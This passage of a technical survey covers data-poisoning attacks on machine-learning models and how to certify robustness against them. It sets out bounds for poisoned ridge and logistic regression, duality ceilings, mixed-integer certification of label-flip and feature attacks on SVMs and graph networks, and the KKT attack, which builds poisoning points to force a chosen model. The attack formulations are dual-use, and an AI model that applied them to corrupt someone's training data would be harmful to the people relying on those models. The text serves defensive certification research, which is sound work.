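One variable needs only a few dozen pieces, but cutting each of ten variables into eight pieces gives more than a billion boxes. An attack on images can have hundreds of thousands of variables, so the method is practical only if it can discard large boxes early, which requires tight ceilings.

*Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) describes how the open-source solver SCIP does this. For each box, SCIP uses interval arithmetic, as in the table, to narrow the variables' ranges or show that the box contains no feasible point. It also replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear ones that every feasible point satisfies. The resulting linear program is a *relaxation*, which allows every feasible point and others too, so its maximum is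 a ceiling on the original problem's maximum in that box. If the relaxation's solution violates an original constraint, SCIP either adds a linear inequality that excludes that solution or divides the box.

#### McCormick's inequalities

The KKT conditions of ridge and logistic regression contain products of attacker variables and weights. The standard relaxation of a product $z = uv$ dates from work by McCormick in 1976. Suppose $u$ lies between $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$, and $v$ between $\underline{v}$ and $\overline{v}$. Then $(u - \underline{u})(v - \underline{v})$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out, and doing the same for the other three pairs of limits, gives

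$$
\begin{aligned}
z &\ge \underline{u}\,v + \underline{v}\,u - \underline{u}\,\underline{v}, & \qquad z &\ge \overline{u}\,v + \overline{v}\,u - \overline{u}\,\overline{v}, \\
z &\le \overline{u}\,v + \underline{v}\,u - \overline{u}\,\underline{v}, & \qquad z &\le \underline{u}\,v + \overline{v}\,u - \underline{u}\,\overline{v} .
\end{aligned}
$$

These are linear in $u$, $v$ and $z$, and no convex relaxation over the same box is tighter. The relaxed $z$ differs from the true product by at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both ranges divides the largest error by four. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026), which applies the same relaxation to setting prices, notes that the relaxation is exact when either range shrinks to a single value.

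Each of the four inequalities uses a bound on $u$ and a bound on $v$. The attacker's features are bounded by assumption, but the learner may choose any weights. If $v$ is unbounded, the relaxation allows $z$, which stands for the product, to take any value whenever $u$ is strictly inside its range. *Tightening McCormick Relaxations for Nonlinear Programs via Dynamic Multivariate Partitioning* (2016) treats variable bounds as critical to the quality of a relaxation. Proving anything about a poisoning attack therefore requires first proving a bound on how far poisoning can move the weights.

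### Ridge regression

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derived limits on the weights of a poisoned ridge regression. Their learner minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, with labels between 0 and 1. For every weight, their theorem gives

$$|w_j| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}\left(\|y\| + \sqrt{q} + \frac{\sum_i y_i + q}{\sqrt{n+q}}\right),$$

where $y$ is the vector of clean labels and $\sigma$ is a singular value of the clean feature matrix. The singular values of a matrix describe how much it stretches vectors in different directions.

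The theorem uses the largest singular value, but its proof uses the smallest. The argument requires the maximum of $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ over all the singular values of the *poisoned* matrix. This ratio rises until $\sigma = \sqrt{\lambda}$ and then falls, so neither the largest nor the smallest singular value always gives the maximum. The smallest works if it is at least $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With two or more categorical features, however, it is zero, because each feature's columns add up to 1 in every row, which makes the columns linearly dependent. The formula then forces every weight to be zero.

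A small counterexample rules out both versions of the theorem. Suppose 100 clean houses are all in neighbourhood A and have label 0, and the attacker adds one house in neighbourhood B with label 1. With $\lambda = 1/101$, the learner gives neighbourhood B a weight of 0.33, but the theorem's limit is 0.11 with the largest singular value and 0 with the smallest. The fitted intercept is 0.34, but the theorem limits it to 0.01. The proof takes the intercept to be the average label, which is correct only if every feature averages zero.

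A simpler argument gives a safe limit on the length of the weight vector. The learner could always set the weights to zero and predict the average label, so the fitted model's training objective cannot be higher than the objective for that choice. This gives $\lambda\|w\|^2 \le V$, where $V$ is the variance of all the labels, including the poisoned ones. The attacker cannot change $V$ because the labels are fixed. In the example, the weight vector has length 0.47 and the limit is 0.995.

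If a limit is too tight, the solver may exclude the best attack and then report a gap of zero, as it may when the constant $M$ is too small for the SVM. This error does not undermine the local attacks on house prices and healthcare data, because their damage was measured on actual fitted models.

Even with the limits in place, Gurobi found proven optima only for toy problems with at most two features of each type and one poisoning point. With up to three poisoning points, it improved its solutions slowly, and its initial ones were no better than those from locally optimising the numerical features. On larger problems it did not get past the initial linear relaxation. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues then turned to the local search that revisits each batch of points.

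### Logistic regression

In the direct single-level problem for logistic regression, the S-shaped logistic function $\sigma$ appears once for every training example, alongside the products of features and weights. Moreira Costa and colleagues remove the logistic functions in four steps, without approximation, leaving only products.

**A test for the right probability.** For each example, clean or poisoned, let $\theta_i = -y_i w^\top x_i$ be the negative of its margin. Its logistic loss is then $\phi(\theta_i)$, where $\phi(\theta) = \log(1+e^\theta)$ is a convex function called the softplus. Its derivative is $\sigma(\theta)$, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The *convex conjugate* of the softplus is

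$$\phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and for every $\theta$ and $\alpha$,

$$\phi(\theta) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha\theta \;\ge\; 0, \quad \text{with equality exactly when } \alpha = \sigma(\theta).$$

The left-hand side, the *Fenchel gap*, measures how far $\alpha$ is from the correct probability. At $\theta = 0$, for example, it is 0 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 0.37 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

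**One inequality for all the examples.** Replace each probability in the learner's gradient equation with a free variable $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i x_i ,$$

where the sum covers clean and poisoning points. On its own this is too permissive, since it lets the attacker pick weights that the learner would never fit. Taking the scalar product with $w$ gives $\sum_i \alpha_i\theta_i = -\lambda\|w\|^2$, so the Fenchel gaps of all the examples add up to $\sum_i [\phi(\theta_i) + \phi^*(\alpha_i)] + \lambda\|w\|^2$. Moreira Costa and colleagues require this sum to be at most zero:

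$$\sum_i \big[\phi(\theta_i) + \phi^*(\alpha_i)\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2 \;\le\; 0 .$$

No gap can be negative, so all must be zero, and every $\alpha_i$ must be the correct probability. One convex inequality therefore replaces $n + q$ nonlinear equations. It is equivalent to requiring that the learner's training problem and its dual have the same value.

**A concave objective.** When the Fenchel gaps are zero, the clean loss, which is convex in the weights, equals

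$$-\sum_{\text{clean}} \phi^*(\alpha_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{poison}} \big[\phi(\theta_k) + \phi^*(\alpha_k)\big] \;-\; \lambda\|w\|^2 ,$$

which is concave.

**New variables for the poisoning points.** The gradient equation still contains the products $\alpha_k x^p_k$. Moreira Costa and colleagues treat each product as a new variable $h_k$, which makes the equation linear. The requirement that every feature lie between 0 and 1 becomes $0 \le h_{kj} \le \alpha_k$. Since $\alpha_k$ is never zero, the attacker can recover the features by dividing $h_k$ by $\alpha_k$. The only non-convex constraints left are

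$$\alpha_k\,\theta_k = -y^p_k\, w^\top h_k , \qquad k = 1, \dots, q .$$

If the data have $d$ features, counting the constant feature, these contain $q(d+1)$ products. For the banknote data with 5% poisoning there are 126 products, and for the larger Spambase there are 4,071.

#### Limits on the weights

McCormick's inequalities need limits here too. Let $N = n + q$, and let $F(w)$ be the total logistic loss on the contaminated data without the regularisation term. With all weights at zero, every example has a loss of $\log 2$, so $F(0) = N\log 2$. At the fitted weights the gradient of $F$ is $-\lambda w^*$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

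$$N\log 2 \;\ge\; F(w^*) + \lambda\|w^*\|^2 ,$$

and therefore $\|w^*\| < \sqrt{N\log 2/\lambda}$. Moreira Costa and colleagues tighten this by noting that $F(w^*)$ cannot be close to zero unless the weights are large. Nothing in the argument relies on a guess, unlike the choice of $M$ for a general constrained learner.

The same inequality bounds the damage from above without any search. The clean loss is part of $F(w^*)$, so it cannot exceed $N\log 2$, whatever features and labels the attacker chooses.

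#### A hundred and twenty-eight hours of computing

Moreira Costa and colleagues ran SCIP on the direct and reformulated problems for eight datasets and four poisoning rates. They ran each version once with the basic limit on the weights and once with tighter limits from extra calculations, for a total of 128 one-hour runs. No run proved an attack optimal. The optimality gaps were between 4.2% and 78.3% for the reformulated problem and between 4.2% and 227% for the direct problem.

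The table gives the results at 5% poisoning with the tighter limits. The losses are totals over the clean training examples.

| Dataset | Loss under the best attack found | Ceiling from the reformulation | Gap, reformulated | Gap, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62.0% | 227.1% |
| College | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23.1% | 66.4% |
| OJ | 150.4 | 180.4 | 19.9% | 55.3% |
| Banknote | 210.0 | 248.8 | 18.5% | 42.9% |
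| Ionosphere | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18.3% | 45.6% |
| fgl | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9.0% | 39.2% |
| Spambase | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Smarket | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The hour of searching did not narrow the direct problem's gaps. SCIP's own ceilings never fell below the formula's (a slightly sharper version of $N\log 2$), so Moreira Costa and colleagues used the formula instead. For the biopsy data, SCIP's ceiling was 661.5, or 3,017 with only the basic limit. The reformulation gave a lower ceiling than the formula in all 32 cases, though only slightly lower in some.

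The smallest gap is not a success either, because the stock-market model is hardly better than a coin toss even on clean data. Its loss is already close to $\log 2$ per example, so its total loss must be close to $N\log 2$.

The extra calculations reduced the ranges of the weights to between 18% and 67% of their former width, but they barely changed the reformulated problem's ceilings. That problem's only non-convex terms involve the poisoning points, and the ranges for those points hardly changed. Each $\alpha_k$ could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Tighter limits on the poisoning points therefore look like the most promising way to close the gaps. The direct problem was more reliable for finding attacks. With the reduced ranges, SCIP found a feasible attack in all 32 cases using the direct problem, compared with 24 using the reformulation.

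#### What a large gap leaves undecided

The worst attack on the biopsy model produces a loss between 45.6, the highest found, and 73.8, the upper bound. Either stronger attacks exist that no method has found, or the upper bound is too high. Different runs mostly found attacks of nearly equal strength, which is weak evidence that the bound is too high.

The ceiling also puts only a weak limit on mistakes. A misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so a total loss of 73.8 allows at most 106 mistakes among the 205 clean training examples. A defender could conclude only that the attacked model classifies at least about half of them correctly, whereas the local attacks lowered test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

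The ceilings also apply to attackers who must use realistic feature values, since SCIP could choose both realistic and unrealistic ones. But an attacker who can choose the labels might exceed every ceiling except the formula's. The ceilings also depend on numerical calculations. Moreira Costa and colleagues kept each $\alpha$ at least $10^{-8}$ away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and this excludes a very small part of the feasible set.

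### A ceiling from duality

Steinhardt and colleagues obtained ceilings in 2017 without solving the bilevel problem. They replaced the attacker's objective, the loss on clean data, with the learner's loss on *all* the training data, including the poisoning points. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the value. It also makes the game zero-sum, because the attacker now maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises. For any function, the largest minimum is at most the smallest maximum, so swapping the order of the players gives a ceiling:

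$$\max_{P}\,\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_0 \cup P} \ell(w; x, y) \;\;\le\;\; \min_{w}\Big\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_0} \ell(w; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\Phi_1} \ell(w; x, y)\Big\} .$$

Here $\varepsilon = q/n$, and $\Phi_1$ is the set of permitted positions for a single point. On the right-hand side, the model is fixed before the attacker chooses the points, so the attacker puts all of them where that model's loss is highest. Any $w$ gives a valid ceiling, and convex optimisation can find the lowest one. The ceiling of $N\log 2$ for logistic regression comes from this argument with $w = 0$, so minimising over the weights might lower it.

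In the three-point example, with total rather than average losses, the model's best choice is also $w = 0$. It then predicts 0 everywhere, so its loss is 1 on the clean points and 1 on the poisoning point, wherever the attacker puts it. This gives an upper bound of 2, while the true worst-case clean loss is 1.417. Swapping the order of the players does not loosen the bound here, because the attack $x = -1$ produces a total loss of 2. The whole gap comes from counting the model's loss on the poisoning point. The attack that maximises the total loss is also a poor guide to the true worst attack, since it raises the clean loss only to 1.

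Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to that point. The points it collects form an attack, and for convex losses the attack's total loss approaches the ceiling as the dataset grows. They applied it to SVMs whose owner first discards points too far from the centre of their class. With the centres known exactly and 30% poisoned data, they certified a test error of at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on either task. Gradient attacks were noticeably weaker than theirs and seemed to get stuck in local optima. On a large collection of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the same defence.

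The certificates assume that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data, which regularisation helps to ensure, and that discarding outliers removes little that matters from the clean data. They also assume that the set $\Phi_1$ is fixed. But a real defender must estimate the class centres from data that may be poisoned, so an attacker can move the centres to let worse points through. At 30% poisoning, this raised the error on the digits to 40%, compared with the 7% certified for exact centres. The method also needs the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing defences during design, not for guaranteeing a deployed model.

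In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) extend the use of duality to an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoning point in response. They assume that each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability and bound the attacker's long-run average damage. So far they can compute the bound for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

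## Can robustness to altered training data be certified with mixed-integer programs?

Mixed-integer programs can certify robustness, but so far only for small training sets and simple or idealised learners. The defender solves the same problem as the attacker, who needs only the best attack found, since it supplies damaging poisoning points. The defender uses the dual bound to obtain a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted attack can change a given prediction, or more than a given number of predictions.

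A local optimum cannot certify robustness, because a better search might still find an attack that changes the prediction. Local search can only prove that a prediction is not robust, by finding a successful attack.

A certificate doesn't always require an optimality gap of zero. A two-class prediction depends only on the sign of the model's score, so the defender only has to prove that the worst attack leaves the sign unchanged. The solver can stop as soon as its bound on the worst-case score has the same sign as the score without an attack.

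An *exact* certification method always either proves a prediction safe or produces an attack that changes it. An *incomplete* method never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it fails to certify some safe ones.

### Label flips

Sabanayagam and colleagues built an exact method for an attacker who flips labels. Their learner is an SVM with a *kernel*, a function that replaces the scalar product $x_i^\top x_j$ with another measure of similarity, $Q_{ij}$, and so allows curved decision boundaries. Let $C = 1/\lambda$, and rescale the dual variables to lie between 0 and $C$. For labels $\tilde y$, the SVM's dual problem is

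$$\min_{0 \le \alpha_i \le C} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde y_i \tilde y_j\, \alpha_i \alpha_j\, Q_{ij} - \sum_i \alpha_i ,$$

and the fitted model gives a test example $t$ the score $\sum_i \tilde y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$. Let $s$ be the class, $+1$ or $-1$, that the model predicts for $t$ when it trains on the true labels $y$. The attacker tries to push the score towards the other class:

$$\min_{\tilde y,\,\alpha} \; s \sum_i \tilde y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i y_i \tilde y_i \ge m - 2q, \quad \alpha \text{ solves the dual for } \tilde y .$$

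Here $m$ is the number of training labels and $q$ is the number the attacker may flip. Each flip lowers the sum in the budget constraint by 2. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is safe.

As with the linear SVM, the KKT conditions can replace the lower level without changing the optimal value. Stationarity now reads

$$\tilde y_i \sum_{j} \tilde y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij} - 1 = u_i - v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the multipliers of the limits on $\alpha_i$. The equation contains products of two labels and a dual variable, which a linear program can't handle. Sabanayagam and colleagues remove them in two rounds. They first introduce a variable $z_j$ for $\tilde y_j \alpha_j$ and require

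$$-\alpha_j \le z_j \le \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j - C(1 - \tilde y_j) \;\le\; z_j \;\le\; C(1 + \tilde y_j) - \alpha_j .$$

Suppose $C = 1$, $\alpha_j = 0.3$ and $\tilde y_j = -1$. The first pair of inequalities puts $z_j$ between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, and the second puts it between $-1.7$ and $-0.3$. Only $z_j = -0.3$ satisfies both pairs, and this equals the product $\alpha_j \tilde y_j$. The same method replaces each product $\tilde y_i z_j$ with a new variable, one for each pair of training examples.

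These are McCormick's inequalities for the product of a label between $-1$ and 1 and a dual variable between 0 and $C$. They usually only bound a product, but they are exact when one of the factors is at an end of its range, as a label always is. A continuous feature can lie anywhere between its limits, so the inequalities leave some slack, and dividing the range into finitely many pieces never removes all of it.

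Only the complementarity conditions are still nonlinear. As with the linear SVM, they can be made linear using 0–1 variables and large constants. Safe values for the constants can be computed from the kernel, because the sum in the stationarity equation never exceeds $C\sum_j |Q_{ij}|$ in absolute value, whichever labels the attacker flips.

These steps involve no approximation and give a mixed-integer linear program with $3m$ binary variables, one for each label and two for each example's complementarity conditions.

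Regularisation also affects how hard the program is to solve. If $C\sum_j |Q_{ij}|$ is below 1 for every training example, no margin can reach 1, so every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$. The score is then $C\sum_i \tilde y_i Q_{ti}$, and the worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, which can be found by sorting. With weaker regularisation (larger $C$), the dual variables change with each flip, so the solver has to search for the worst attack. Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute the failure of their exact method on one seven-class dataset to larger values of $C$.

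#### One attack for the whole test set

The program above lets the attacker choose new flips for every test example. In practice the learner trains once, so the attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set. The *collective* version adds a 0–1 variable for each test example, equal to 1 if its prediction changes, and maximises the sum of these variables. The sum is a whole number, so a dual bound of 12.7, for example, proves that no attack changes more than 12 predictions.

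### From an SVM to a very wide network

Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so its KKT conditions can't replace the lower level exactly. Sabanayagam and colleagues get round this by studying networks so wide that training them is equivalent to training an SVM. The equivalence uses the *neural tangent kernel*. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, the kernel is

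$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[ \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j) \right],$$

where the average is over the random initial parameters. The scalar product measures how much the output for $x_i$ rises when a small gradient step raises the output for $x_j$.

These gradients change during training, but they change less in wider networks, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant. If an infinitely wide network has a linear output layer and learns by gradient descent on the hinge loss, with a squared penalty on the output weights, it makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel. Many architectures have an explicit formula for the kernel, so computing the certificate doesn't require training a network.

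For a network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, the outputs of the network and the SVM differ by at most a constant times $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The factor $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$ is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the theory doesn't yet provide the constant, so we can't use the bound to calculate how wide a particular network has to be. The method is exact for infinitely wide networks but gives no numerical guarantee for finite ones.

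### How many flips the models withstand

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network using its own features and those of its neighbours. These tasks suit the method because they usually come with few labels. Two of the datasets, Cora-ML and Citeseer, contain scientific papers linked by citations. When reduced to its two largest classes, each dataset has about 1,240 papers, only 20 of them labelled for training, so flipping one label changes 5% of the training labels.

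With one flip on Cora-ML, the most robust architecture made correct and certifiably safe predictions for 79.1% of the papers. An ordinary neural network, which ignores the citations, did so for 22.7%. Because the method is exact, this difference comes from the models, not from the quality of the bounds. However, the ranking of architectures varied between datasets.

With four flips on Cora-ML, no prediction was safe for any architecture. Each paper has some set of four flips that changes its prediction, but no single set can change them all. The table shows the collective results for the graph convolutional network, a standard architecture, on samples of 50 test nodes. Each figure is the percentage of predictions that the worst single attack leaves unchanged, whether or not they were correct. Polblogs is a network of political blogs.

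| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 21.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

On Cora-ML and Polblogs, the attacker gains almost nothing from the fourth, fifth and sixth flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found this plateau on several datasets and don't know its cause. A few flips may be enough to make the model predict the same class for every node. Nodes it already placed in that class keep their predictions. To change those too, the attack must reverse the two classes, which requires flipping about half the labels. This would explain why the plateaus lie a little below 50%, and why four different architectures all end up between 41% and 43% on Polblogs after five or six flips. The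 explanation fits Citeseer less well, because the decline there is steadier.

#### Solving times

Certifying a single prediction on the two-class citation data took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The collective program took 4.2 hours on average, and up to three days in rare cases. Trying every possible set of label flips seems feasible in these experiments, although Sabanayagam and colleagues write that this is the only alternative and is infeasible beyond one or two flips. There are about a million ways to label 20 examples, and each requires fitting an SVM to them. At a thousand fits per second, trying them all would take less than 20 minutes, and each fit gives the predictions for the whole test set.

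Integer programming becomes necessary with more labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues also ran the method on synthetic graphs with 40 labels, which have about $10^{12}$ possible labellings, and on the full Citeseer data, with six classes and 120 labels. On Citeseer, an exact certificate took between 1 and 30 minutes per node. The graph convolutional network classified 66% of the nodes correctly without an attack, but only 10.7% were both correct and certifiably safe if an attacker could flip one label, and none were if the attacker could flip two.

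The exact program took too long for the seven-class version of Cora-ML, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a relaxed version that treats each class separately and lets the attacker choose different flips for each. The relaxed version took about 20 minutes per node on average. On Citeseer, where they could compare the two, it certified almost as many predictions as the exact one.

Methods for larger datasets usually split the training data into parts, fit a model to each part and combine the models' predictions by vote, so that one poisoned example can affect only one vote. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to a model trained in the normal way. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports that existing methods of this kind fail on common graph datasets, which have too few labels and links to divide.

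### Changes to features

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses the same SVM and KKT conditions for an attacker who alters features. In its main experiments, the attacker controls some of the nodes and can shift each of their features by up to $\delta$. The features enter the SVM's dual problem only through the kernel, so the bilinear products are now $\alpha_j \tilde Q_{ij}$, where $\tilde Q$ is the kernel after the attack. Both factors are continuous, so linear constraints can't represent the product exactly, even with 0–1 variables.

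Instead, Gosch and colleagues compute a lower limit $Q^L_{ij}$ and an upper limit $Q^U_{ij}$ for each entry of the altered kernel. They introduce a variable $Z_{ij}$ for the product and require

$$\alpha_j Q^L_{ij} \le Z_{ij} \le \alpha_j Q^U_{ij} .$$

This gives a mixed-integer linear program, but the program allows each entry of the kernel to vary independently. Suppose two clean training examples are identical. Altering a third example must change its similarity to both by the same amount, but the relaxed program can raise one similarity and lower the other. The solver may therefore return a kernel that no change to the features could produce. The prediction is safe if the program's minimum is positive; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

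The limits on the entries widen quickly when there are many features. If the attacker controls nodes $i$ and $j$, their scalar product can change by at most

$$\delta\left(\|x_i\|_1 + \|x_j\|_1\right) + \delta^2 d ,$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. In these experiments, 384 numbers represent the text of each Cora-ML paper. For two vectors of length 1 with that many entries, a shift of only 0.01 per feature can allow a change of up to 0.43, although the scalar product itself always lies between $-1$ and 1.

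Gosch and colleagues' method certified some predictions on two-class data even when the attacker could alter every labelled node slightly. A method that allows arbitrary replacement of the controlled nodes could certify nothing in this setting. To see how many safe predictions their method misses, they compared it with a gradient attack. The share of predictions the method certified was close to the share that survived the attack when $\delta$ was small, but the gap grew with $\delta$. Some of the gap may come from the attack, a local search that may miss successful changes.

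The incompleteness also makes architectures hard to compare. Gosch and colleagues found that graph networks generally had more certified predictions than ordinary networks, and that a graph network with linear activations did particularly well. They suggest that part of its advantage may come from tighter bounds on the kernel, since these bounds are attainable for linear activations but not for the usual non-linear ones.

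Certifying one node took from a few seconds to a minute on two-class Cora-ML and up to 10 hours on the seven-class version. The method also covers backdoor attacks in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test node, since altering the test node only widens the limits on that node's kernel entries.

### Encoding the steps of training

KKT conditions describe the point where training ends. A defender can instead write down the steps that lead there. Gradient training starts from initial parameters $\theta^{(0)}$ and repeats the update

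$$\theta^{(k)} = \theta^{(k-1)} - \frac{\eta}{|B_k|}\sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta^{(k-1)}; x_i, y_i) ,$$

where $B_k$ is the batch of examples for step $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Given the initial parameters and the order of the examples, these equations determine the final model for any training data, so they can replace the lower level. They don't require a convex training problem, and they apply even if training stops before it reaches an optimum. But the number of variables grows with the number of steps, whereas the KKT conditions are the same size however long training takes.

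#### Intervals

The least computationally demanding way to use these equations is to calculate a range for each parameter after every step. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin et al., 2025) bounds the reachable parameters and uses these bounds to derive a limit on the attacker's success. However, simple interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other.

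For example, suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the gradient is $\theta$, and the step size is $0.5$. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, the update halves it, so the new value lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the old parameter and the gradient as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, which gives a range from $-0.5$ to 1, three times as wide as the true one. Over many steps, such errors can make the computed ranges too wide to be useful.

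#### Exact within a step

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) solves this problem by encoding each update exactly, with the network's outputs, the loss, the gradients and the update written as constraints. Corners in the activation functions and the hinge loss require 0–1 variables, and multiplying weights by features or gradients gives bilinear terms. A solver then minimises and maximises each new parameter, so each step takes two optimisation problems per parameter. The method carries only the resulting ranges to the next step, so it loses any relation between parameters and is still incomplete.

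Lorenz and colleagues tested it on a two-dimensional problem with 100 training examples and a network with 102 parameters. When the attacker could shift every feature by 0.001, their method and two earlier ones all certified correct predictions for about 82% of the test examples. At a shift of 0.01, their method still certified 81.4%, while the earlier ones certified 71.5% and 69.0%. On breast cancer data with 30 features, their method certified only 51% at a shift of 0.01, compared with 38% for the one earlier method they tested there.

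The extra precision takes much more computation. One pass through the two-dimensional data took 19 seconds even with the smallest shifts, compared with a few hundredths of a second for the earlier methods. Increasing the number of parameters from 102 to 152 raised the time for the first pass from 4.8 to 27.7 seconds.

The method can also handle errors not caused by an attacker. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults in which some answers were missing. They showed that 95.8% of its test predictions would stay the same however the gaps were filled. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

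#### Exact for the whole of training

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the constraints from every training step, the attacker's choices and the final test into a single problem. This is a *mixed-integer quadratically constrained program*, in which some variables are whole numbers and constraints may contain products of two variables. Its global optimum is the worst attack on that particular training run. The formulation covers neural networks with several layers, but all the experiments used a single linear layer. The solver, Gurobi, had one hour for each problem.

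| Dataset | Training examples | Features | What the attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 examples | Worst attack proved |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | 10 | Change 50 labels by up to 0.5 | Worst attack proved |
| Half-moons (synthetic) | 100 | 9 | Flip labels | Worst attack proved for up to 5 flips, time limit reached from 6 |

In the diabetes experiment, the attacker maximised the average loss during training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate, so the model never converged. A KKT formulation couldn't represent this attack because it assumes that the learner reaches an optimum.

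When the solver ran out of time on the half-moons dataset, its dual bound still gave a valid but inexact certificate. Incomplete methods certified nothing in any of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each example has more influence on the model.

Proving an attack optimal required improving the two bounds separately. On the iris data, tighter limits on the model's scores and separate variables for the replacement examples lowered the dual bound faster, but they hardly helped the solver find better attacks. A local search that retrained the model on many candidate attacks at once quickly found strong ones. For label flips, the same search can also prove optimality by trying every possibility, but only up to about four flips, so the integer program seems to have extended the proofs on the half-moons by only one flip.

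These certificates apply to one choice of initial parameters and one order of the training examples. If the learner shuffles the data differently, the defender has to solve the problem again. Certificates based on the neural tangent kernel don't depend on a particular choice of initial parameters, but they are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

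## What is gained by fixing the target model first?

Fixing the target model first splits the attack into two smaller problems. The attacker chooses a damaging target model $\bar w$, then looks for poisoning points that make the learner fit it. For SVMs, the second problem becomes convex. The split works because the points affect the attacker's objective $A(w)$ only through the fitted weights.

Mei and Zhu's attacker also had a target model, but their search refitted the learner at every step. If the attacker instead puts the target into the learner's stationarity condition, the weights become constants:

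$$\sum_{k=1}^{q} \nabla_w\,\ell(\bar w; x^p_k, y^p_k) = -G, \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_w\,\ell(\bar w; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \bar w .$$

The vector $G$ is the gradient of the clean training objective at the target, and the attacker computes it once. The poisoning points only have to cancel it, and checking whether they do requires no training.

In the three-point example, the attainable weights run from $-1/6$ to $1/2$, and the attacker picks the target $w = -1/6$ because it has the highest clean loss. The learner's equation is then a quadratic in $x$ alone, and its solution is $x = -3$, the global optimum. The attacker can pick the best target here because the attainable weights are known. With many features, nobody has such a simple description of them, so the attacker has to guess a good target.

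### The KKT attack

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, call their version of this method the KKT attack. It uses $q_+$ copies of one point $x_+$ with label $+1$ and $q_-$ copies of one point $x_-$ with label $-1$. Written with total losses, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-,\,q_+,\,q_-} \; \big\| G + q_+ \nabla_w\,\ell(\bar w; x_+, +1) + q_- \nabla_w\,\ell(\bar w; x_-, -1) \big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_+ + q_- = q ,$$

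with both points in their permitted sets. If the minimum is zero, the learner fits the target exactly. If the vector inside the norm still has length $r$, strong convexity guarantees that the fitted weights lie within $r/\lambda$ of the target.

For an SVM, a point with a margin below 1 has the gradient $-yx$, which does not contain the weights at all. The problem becomes

$$\min \; \big\| G - q_+ x_+ + q_- x_- \big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar w^\top x_+ \le 1, \quad -\bar w^\top x_- \le 1, \quad q_+ + q_- = q .$$

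(The paper prints $x_+$ in both margin constraints, but the second should contain $x_-$.) If $q_+$ and $q_-$ are fixed and the permitted set for each label is convex, the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds its global optimum. Koh and colleagues solve the problem for a range of values of $q_+$ and $q_-$. For logistic regression, the gradient also contains the probability of the wrong label, which depends on $x$, and the problem in this form is not convex.

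#### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that if some set of poisoning points makes a two-class SVM or logistic regression fit a given model, then copies of just two distinct points, one positive and one negative, also do so without increasing the total number of points.

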